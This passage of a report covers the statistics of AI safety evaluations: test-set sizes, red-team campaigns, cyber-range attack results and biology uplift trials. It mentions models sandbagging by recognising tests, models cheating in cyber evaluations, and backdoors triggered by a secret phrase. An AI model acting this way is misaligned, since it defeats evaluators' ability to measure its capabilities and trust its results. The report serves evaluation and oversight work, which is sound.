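The developer's record with earlier models is also weaker evidence than a drug or aircraft maker's record. If four of a developer's earlier models were safe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance that the next one is safe, but only if it resembles them. Developers train each new model to be more capable, so it differs from earlier models in the respect that matters here.

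Drugs and aircraft also don't change their behaviour when tested, though patients do, so drug trials hide from them who received the drug. An AI model may sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, and evaluators cannot easily hide the test from it. The nearest industrial precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the open road, and European regulators then added road tests to the laboratory ones. For the most dangerous capabilities, AI evaluators have no equivalent of the road test, because they would have to wait for someone to misuse the model.

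## What a test with no harmful results proves

Developers often justify releasing a model by reporting that it produced no harmful outputs in a test. Two papers from 2026 calculate how much such a result proves. Kaur, in a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, audits eight public sets of test prompts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi study tests for dangerous capabilities, in a paper whose abstract is on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026 site.

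The two papers use the same arithmetic but count different things. Most of the prompts in Kaur's audit ask for something harmful, and a model passes by refusing. A clean result puts an upper bound on how often the model gives harmful answers, but the model may still be able to produce them for a user who gets around the refusals. A capability test has to measure the most the model can do.

### What 520 clean prompts support

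AdvBench, one of the eight sets, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar requests would lead to about 5,700 harmful answers.

Whether 520 prompts are enough depends on how rare the harm is. The table shows how often a model with a given true rate produces a clean result:

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
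|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests passes the 520-prompt test more often than not. To keep the chance of a false pass under 5%, evaluators need 299 prompts if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, and 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000. Seven of the eight sets have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none is large enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

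Kaur's audit uses only the number of prompts in each set and assumed harm rates based on published estimates. It doesn't assess the quality of the prompts, and two of the eight sets don't measure harmful answers. One tests whether a model refuses too often, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz about safety. The finding that the sets are too small to detect rare harms still holds, because it follows from their size.

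### From a loss ratio to a number of prompts

How much a clean result should change a certifier's mind depends on how likely a dangerous model and an acceptable model each are to produce it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the ratio is near 1, the odds barely change and the certifier has learned almost nothing.

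Kaur compares a dangerous model with harm rate *p* to an acceptable one with half that rate. For a clean result on *n* prompts, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for a test with no harmful results is 0.77. That result would lower a certifier's probability of danger from 50% to 44%. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%.

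One harmful output in the same test can point either way:

| Dangerous rate | Odds of danger after 520 clean prompts | Odds of danger after one harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | fall by a factor of 14 | fall by a factor of 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | fall by a factor of 1.3 | rise by a factor of 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | fall by a factor of 1.03 | rise by a factor of 1.9 |

In the first row, a dangerous model would give about five harmful answers, so even a test with one is evidence of safety. Kaur correctly describes a clean result in this row as stronger evidence than a single failure, but this is less surprising than it sounds because both are evidence of safety here. For rare harms, a single harmful output nearly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, while a clean result hardly changes them.

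The cost rule turns this into a sample size. A regulator with a loss ratio of 100 should certify only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. From even odds, a clean result has to bring the likelihood ratio down to 0.01, and solving the formula for *n* gives:

| Dangerous rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

These numbers depend on the assumption that an acceptable model has exactly half the dangerous rate. Kaur chose a half by convention, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 459 clean prompts would be enough in the first row. If its rate were nine tenths of the dangerous rate, the regulator would need 4,562 prompts.

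The loss ratio affects the size of the test less than the dangerous rate does, because it enters through a logarithm. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the first row from 915 to 1,372, while making the dangerous rate ten times lower increases the number tenfold. People trying to agree on the size of a test should therefore spend most of their time debating which rate is dangerous.

### Safe models rarely come out clean

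Requiring 915 prompts with no harmful answers fails acceptable models even more often than the 29-attempt test did. An acceptable model, with a rate of 1 in 200, gives four or five harmful answers in 915 prompts on average, and gives none only 1% of the time. The same is true of the other two rows in the table.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat certification as a one-sided test, with a success rate at or above the threshold as the null hypothesis, and derive its *power curves*. A power curve shows how likely a test is to certify a model, for each true rate the model might have. Here are some points on the curves for two tests that allow no harmful outputs, where the dangerous rate is 1 in 100:

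| True rate | Passes 299 prompts | Passes 915 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 91% |

The longer, 915-prompt test protects the public better, but a model ten times safer than the threshold still fails it more often than not. If evaluators instead run 5,000 prompts and allow up to 29 harmful outputs, the evidence still meets the regulator's standard, and a model that produces harmful outputs at half the threshold rate passes about 82% of the time. A developer that wants to prove a modest margin of safety should therefore plan for 5,000 prompts.

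A prompt set large enough to show that a model's rate of harmful results is below 1% can still be far too small to show that the model is safer than the last one, since both models' rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, evaluators need about 3,679 prompts for each model. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting that fall, and the best of the eight sets has a 59% chance.

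In their abstract, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi don't name the published evaluations they found underpowered. Their finding also depends on how they read the accompanying policies, which seldom state the threshold as a success rate. Twenty attempts with no harmful results are enough for a threshold of 15% but too few for one of 10%, so a developer accused of running an underpowered test could reply that the critics chose the wrong threshold. Developers could avoid this dispute by publishing the threshold before the test.

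No realistic test is large enough to certify a model against very rare harms. Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With a loss ratio of 100, that limit allows certification only if the dangerous rate is above roughly 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that below some such rate, regulators should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other evidence. The limit of 100,000 is a guess, and it probably depends more on the difficulty of writing that many different prompts and grading the answers reliably than on computing time.

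Evaluators can sometimes get around the limit by counting a more common event. If a grader counts partial help as harmful, the rate of counted events goes up and a test of feasible size can bound it. The bound also covers full help, which happens at most as often as the counted events.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these calculations treat prompts as independent, but test sets often consist of a few templates with varied wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

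Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones.

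The upper bound would then rise from 0.57% to about 2% by the rule of three. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a model in which each family has its own harm rate. Under the same assumptions, one such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is still twice what a developer would get by counting prompts.

Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, after sampling five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. These counts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic counted bad prompts, not bad responses. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from developers, Kaur found only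 one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how strongly the results were correlated.

### Human attackers and positive controls

A skilled attacker chooses each prompt based on the answers to earlier ones, rather than working through a fixed list, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. To get a second trial, evaluators have to start again with a different attacker, or at least one with no memory of the first campaign.

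What a developer may claim depends heavily on whether each prompt or each campaign counts as one trial. Suppose an expert sends 100 prompts in one campaign and gets nothing harmful. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per prompt would be 3%, at 95% confidence. But at the same confidence level, one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. Ten failed campaigns still leave a bound of 26%.

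Campaigns can still provide strong evidence, because a good attacker succeeds against a dangerous model far more often than a single prompt does. What matters is the gap between two elicitation rates, namely how often the campaign gets harmful output from a dangerous model and how often it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for a failed campaign is

(1 − rate for a dangerous model) / (1 − rate for an acceptable model)

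Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If dangerous models responded harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable models to half as many, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide the same evidence. Starting from even odds, three failed campaigns would bring the odds of danger below the 1 in 100 required by the regulator with a loss ratio of 100.

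Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the grader counts harmless answers as harmful. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, which cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the other kind of campaign, even though both kinds have the same success rate against dangerous models. If the campaign succeeded equally often against dangerous and acceptable models, a failure would prove nothing.

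Interpreting a null result requires running the same campaign on a positive control, a model known to be dangerous. If the campaign succeeds 20% of the time on the control and 10% of the time on acceptable models, a null result lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 47%. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their campaigns succeed on them.

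The control also needs a decent sample size. If ten control campaigns out of ten succeed, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the elicitation rate is above 74%. At 74%, and with a 10% rate for acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 3.5 instead of 9. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, evaluators need 29 successes in 29 campaigns. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because evaluators need a model they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on that rate, which is conservative.

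Published reports often omit details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that none listed the elicitation conditions well. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example. Anthropic remarked that its scores were not directly comparable to those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The post's author assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason and asked the company to explain. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's elicitation was worse without knowing the conditions of both tests.

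Sandbagging, which a positive control can miss, also limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognising the test and, if it does, refuses everything. Then the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot fall below 0.3, however many prompts the evaluators run, because all the results depend on whether the model recognises the test. Starting from even odds, the probability of danger stays above 23%. Kaur makes this point in terms of information theory and considers the behaviour of adaptive testing for rare harms the most important open question about the limits in the paper.

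### Stopping early

Evaluators who test a model on expensive tasks want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but changing the plan midway leads to extra false passes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, a 1940s method that sets the stopping rules in advance. After each attempt, the evaluators update the likelihood ratio. They certify the model if the ratio falls below a lower limit, refuse if it rises above an upper limit, and otherwise continue testing.

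Take the earlier example, with a danger threshold of a 10% success rate and a safe model that succeeds 2% of the time. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, and each success multiplies it by 5. One success therefore cancels about 19 failures. A suitable rule works as follows:

- Certify after 34 failed attempts if the model has had no successes, after 53 if it has had one, after 72 if it has had two, and so on in steps of 19.
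- Refuse if the very first attempt succeeds, if the second success comes before 20 failures, if the third comes before 39, and so on in steps of 19.

Under this rule, a model at the threshold passes just under 5% of the time, and the 2% model fails about 11% of the time. The fixed plan with 61 attempts and two allowed successes has nearly the same error rates, but the sequential test takes about 46 attempts on average for the 2% model, and half of the time it finishes within 34. The average saving of a quarter is less than the 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give as the maximum.

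The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how long the test will be. In this example, a safe model needs more than 100 attempts about one time in 40. Evaluators with a fixed budget have to cap the test and decide in advance to refuse any model that reaches the cap, or they lose the guarantee against false passes.

### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and which error grows depends on how they combine the results.

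When a model must pass every test, adding tests makes it more likely that a model below the danger threshold will fail. Suppose evaluators use the 61-attempt plan for ten capabilities, and a model has a 2% success rate on each. It passes any one test 88% of the time, but if the results are independent, it passes all ten only 27% of the time. Raising this to about 91% requires 116 attempts per capability, with up to six successes allowed.

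Testing ten capabilities instead of one doesn't raise the limit on the chance of a false pass, provided the model must pass every test. A model that is dangerous in even one capability passes the test for that capability at most 5% of the time, so it passes all ten at most 5% of the time. The certifier therefore doesn't need a stricter standard for each test.

The chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of capabilities if the developer makes a separate claim about each. If a model is exactly at the threshold in all ten capabilities, evaluators have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. The chance of a false pass also grows if a model needs to pass only one of several tests of the same capability.

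The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten claims and a joint error rate of 5%, each claim is allowed 0.5%. The smallest test that can show a model is below a 10% threshold when no harmful results occur then grows from 29 attempts to 51. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on a method by Simes, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest has to meet the 0.5% standard, the next 1%, and so on up to 5%. This correction is easier to pass, but the basic Simes test shows only that the model is below the threshold on at least one capability, which is of little use to a certifier who needs to know about all of them. Evaluators need an extended version to find out which capabilities are below the threshold.

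*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that organisations should worry less about using the Bonferroni correction, even though more powerful corrections exist. Anyone can check the sample sizes it requires, it gives valid confidence intervals, and it combines with sequential monitoring without extra assumptions. These advantages matter for AI evaluations because regulators and the public have to check the developer's arithmetic.

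*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that support medical decisions, applies a one-sided test to each of eight criteria. It adjusts for the number of tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which applies the full Bonferroni standard to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. Each criterion gets a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In a demonstration on synthetic patients with test sets of 2,000, one criterion was inconclusive because its interval, from 0.042 to 0.066, included the threshold. The separate verdict is useful because it identifies the criteria that the data don't settle, where the outcome depends on the burden of proof.

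### Average performance and worst cases

The formulas assume that evaluators draw their tests at random from the tasks they care about. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from the set, but real attackers don't take their tasks from that set.

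Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with that of 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows only that the test prompts don't represent ordinary use. They may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

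Evaluators can't certify everything, even when they know the full range of tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) separates average from worst-case performance and proves what a finite test can show about each.

Evaluators can certify a model's average success rate by testing it on random tasks, without assuming anything about how the model works. By a standard inequality, 738 random tasks are enough to estimate any model's average to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If the model will serve 100 groups of users whose tasks have nothing in common, evaluators need roughly 100 times as many tests to estimate the average for each group. If the tasks overlap, they can draw from a common pool and reweight the results for each group. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the groups overlap and grows only slowly with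 the number of groups.

A worst-case claim, such as the claim that no prompt will make the model produce a certain output, covers every input. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests, which observe only the model's answers, can't support such claims in general. Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a program accepts 2^40 different inputs, about 1.1 trillion. Someone flips a coin and gives the evaluator either a perfect program or one that fails on 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random place. If the program is flawed, an evaluator who runs up to 137 million tests still has at least a 75% chance of seeing no failure. In that case the evaluator can't tell which program was tested, so any estimate of the number of failures will be off by more than 1,000 for one of the two. Even a very simple program can fail this way, because it only needs to check whether the input lies between two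 numbers.

The flawed program fails on about two inputs in a billion, so an evaluator who certified its average performance would be right. That certification is enough if users choose inputs at random, but not if an attacker can search for the inputs that fail or already knows them.

The proof covers logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove them. They also give a case where testing works. A parity function computes whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests expose a wrong one with a probability above 99.9%. Testing works here because the evaluator knows that the program is a parity function, and no parity function can be wrong on only a few inputs.

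A model that can plan one kind of network attack can probably plan related ones, so a dangerous capability should show up across many tasks, not just a few prompts. This is a reasonable argument for relying on average success rates, but it depends on an assumption about how models learn, which evaluators have to defend for each model. The assumption fails if someone has trained the model to help only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

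## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

A model can answer a harmful question in seconds, but an attack on a computer network can take it hours and millions of tokens (word fragments), so evaluators judge this capability from a handful of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can complete such an attack from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and covers 4 subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per run. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

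AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished none of its ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

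| Model | Runs finished | True rates compatible with the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

These intervals are exact. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes in ten runs would happen 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would happen equally often.

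With a danger threshold of 10% per run, whether a model passes again depends on the choice of null hypothesis. If the certifier presumes safety, the April version of Mythos Preview would pass, although it took over the whole network in three of its ten runs. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would do at least that well 7% of the time, which is above the 5% significance level. If the certifier presumes danger, Opus 4.6 would fail even though it never succeeded, because zero successes in ten runs leave a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26% on its success rate.

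Ten runs are still much better than three. A model with a true success rate of 30% fails every run in 3% of ten-run tests, 17% of five-run tests and 34% of three-run tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6. At that price, the 29 clean runs needed to certify a model against a 10% threshold would cost about $2,500, and the 299 needed for a 1% threshold about $25,000. Developers could afford this, so the price of computing doesn't explain why evaluators stop at ten runs. Long runs do, however, take up time before a release.

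New networks are harder to get than new runs. In May AISI had only two ranges of this kind. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. An interval from ten runs on one network applies only to further runs on that network. If success depended entirely on which network the model faced, the ten runs would count as a single trial, and even if all ten failed, the upper bound on the success rate across networks would be 95%.

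### From one attempt to one attacker

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To keep an attacker's chance below 10% over 100 attempts, a certifier needs to show that the success rate per attempt is at most about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, this takes 2,844 runs without a success, which would cost about $240,000 at $85 each. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of attempts the attacker can make.

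Ten failed attempts provide almost no evidence about whether an attacker who also makes ten attempts would succeed. At 95% confidence, they rule out only success rates above 26% per attempt, and at a 26% rate the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A determined attacker could easily afford 100 attempts, which would cost about $8,500 with Opus 4.6 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run). However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by July, got about as far as Opus 4.5 and would cost about $46 a run.

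Whether 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success depends on why attempts fail. Suppose a model always succeeds against 1% of networks and never against the rest. An attacker who tries 100 times against one company then has a 1% chance, while an attacker who tries once against each of 100 companies has a 63% chance. A real company might also notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out, which The Last Ones doesn't simulate. But an attacker who keeps the access gained in each failed attempt does better than the formula predicts. The certifier therefore has to say whether the limit applies to a single target or to all the targets an attacker might try.

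### Budget, tools and checkpoint

A success rate on The Last Ones applies only to the token budget, tools and model version tested. More runs under the same conditions don't show what rate someone with a larger budget or better tools would get.

AISI saw this in a separate set of shorter tasks, where it limited models to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare them over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but it solved the sixth every time only after AISI removed the limit. More attempts under the limit would have measured the model's success rate on that task more precisely, but would not have shown that the limit was lowering it.

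Evaluators with a billion tokens could run 100 attempts of 10 million tokens each or ten attempts of 100 million. If every attempt failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3% for the short attempts and 26% for the long ones. But the 3% bound applies only to attackers who stop after 10 million tokens. A model that needs 30 million tokens to finish would fail every short attempt, no matter how many the evaluators ran. For a dangerous capability, the ten long attempts are usually the better choice.

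Even 100 million tokens may be too few. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave five models that budget on The Last Ones, with five runs each. Three were still improving when they ran out of tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had done so at a high average number of steps.

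A certifier could try to allow for this with a safety margin based on how much earlier models gained from a larger budget, but McFadyen and colleagues found that these gains vary too much to make the margin simple to set. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, with a spread across models of 11 points. Nearly doubling the budget on a set of software tasks added only 0.3 points. Newer models also usually scored higher at large budgets, so a margin measured on last year's model is probably too small for this year's.

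Feedback also affects how much extra attempts help. On a set of expert-level exam questions, letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right. AISI's network tests told models whether they had succeeded, which seems right, since an attacker usually finds out.

The change of checkpoint is harder to interpret. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do, but these results alone are weak evidence for that. If the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, the older version would get three or fewer 18% of the time. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80%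 chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Stronger evidence comes from Cooling Tower, which the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that certifies one checkpoint and releases a later one is relying on tests of a version it didn't release.

### Twenty-three successes with the same flaw

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds on the two Astra models' true success rates are 78% and 76%, respectively. A dozen runs are enough to show that a model is above a threshold when it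 is this far above it.

But a configuration error gave the models more access to the network at the start than AISI had intended. All 23 successful runs shared this error, so the calculation can't reveal it, and another hundred runs would have started with the same extra access. The intervals only estimate how often the models succeed with that access. AISI plans to test separately how often they succeed from outside the network.

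Other features of the test push the estimate in different directions, by amounts nobody has measured. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that made the network easier to attack than a real one, including that it had no security team and that AISI had to turn off a Windows protection. AISI also disabled the models' own safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability. But better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have made the models faster or more capable, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

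A recorded success can also mislead if the model achieved it by cheating, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators have to read the run records to find out how the model succeeded.

The result should also make certifiers cautious about priors based on expert judgment. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. A certifier who used that forecast as a prior would have assigned a very low initial probability of danger to a model that then succeeded in every attempt.

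### Estimating a success rate nobody has observed

When every run fails, evaluators can look at how far each one got. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview. Step counts distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that makes little progress, and they can warn evaluators that the next model may finish.

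An average number of steps can't be converted into a success rate, though. A model that always stops at step 16 and a model that finishes half its runs and fails the rest immediately both average 16 steps. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. If all of a model's runs stop early, the evaluators also have no data on the later steps.

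Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in 2024. They tested each milestone of a task separately, starting from a prepared state, and multiplied the success rates. If a task has two halves and the model passes each 1 time in 20, it completes the whole task 1 time in 400. A hundred complete runs would most likely produce no successes, and only about five would reach the second half. Testing each half separately 100 times takes roughly the same effort, since each run covers only part of the task, and gives a much more stable estimate.

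The method can also produce very low upper bounds. In tests by Phuong and colleagues, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this record in their calculations. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, at 97.5% probability. Forty failed attempts at the complete task would have given an upper bound of 8.8% at the same confidence level, more than 200 times higher.

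Some of that difference comes from the prior. Phuong and colleagues used a flat prior for each milestone, and multiplying several flat priors favours low success rates. With four milestones, the combined prior gives an 80% probability, before any testing, that the success rate for the whole task is below 10%. The effect grows with the number of milestones. If evaluators treated the 32 steps of The Last Ones as milestones and a model passed every step ten times out of ten, the method would estimate its chance of completing the attack at about 6%. A developer could therefore make a model look safer by dividing the task into more milestones.

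The method also assumes that the milestones are the only route to the goal. In a 2024 critique that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, comparing the estimates with real success rates over 100 runs of each task. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true rate lay inside the interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer, the true rate lay inside the interval for only three, and the method generally underestimated it. Models had skipped milestones, done them in a different order, guessed, or found a solution that the evaluators hadn't thought of.

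Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a certifier because they lead to false passes. The underestimate probably grows as models improve, since a more capable model has more ways to solve a task. The critique did find the method suitable for some narrow tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where a model has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address in that order.

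The prepared states can also push the estimate too high or too low, depending on who produced them. In the one task where the estimate failed even under the strict count, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and the model did badly when it continued from their poor work. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, against a true rate of 1%.

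If a model fails a milestone every time, Phuong and colleagues turn to a method called *expert best-of-N*. At each turn the model produces *N* possible next actions, and the evaluators rank them by how likely the model was to choose them. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the action in position *i* counts as a probability of

1 / (*i* × (*i* + 1))

so the first position counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. Multiplying these numbers over the whole task gives the estimated success rate.

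This method measures how much help the model needed, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed alone. Each turn halves the estimate even when the model's first choice is always right, so after ten turns the method gives 1 in 1,024 for a model that might succeed every time. Adding a trivial step to the end of a task, such as printing a greeting, halves the estimate again. The estimate also depends on which expert makes the choices, and it has no confidence interval.

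As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would reproduce a human-written solution word for word. Because this counts only one of many possible solutions, it gives a lower limit on the success rate, but a certifier needs an upper limit.

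## Two trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

A biological weapon needs someone to do the laboratory work, so evaluators test people as well as models. They compare a group that has an AI model with a control group that doesn't, and call the improvement *uplift*. Both groups can use the internet, because Anthropic and others want to know what a model adds to the help that anyone can already get.

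Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone with AI does, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

A danger threshold stated as a ratio needs a baseline success rate, because a larger ratio can mean fewer additional successes. If AI raises the number of successes among 1,000 people from 1 to 5, the uplift is fivefold, but only four more people succeed. If it raises the number from 200 to 400, the uplift is twofold, and 200 more people succeed.

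### Anthropic's planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants each wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon but did no laboratory work. The groups had 8 to 10 participants each, hired through outside contractors, and each participant had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

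| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out danger.

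That was the right reading, because the limit should apply to the upper bound on the uplift, not the average. Anthropic's description of the trial doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations of individual scores and each group had nine people, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.5 for Opus 4 and about 2.4 for Sonnet 4. Only Sonnet 4 is then below the limit of 2.8, which matches Anthropic's verdicts on the two models. A trial that measured the same uplift for Opus 4 would have needed about 85 people per group to get the bound below 2.8. If the ± figures are instead standard errors of the averages, the bound for Opus 4 is above 6 and neither model is below the limit.

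### Why Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time had a danger threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Such models needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and stronger protection against theft of the model.

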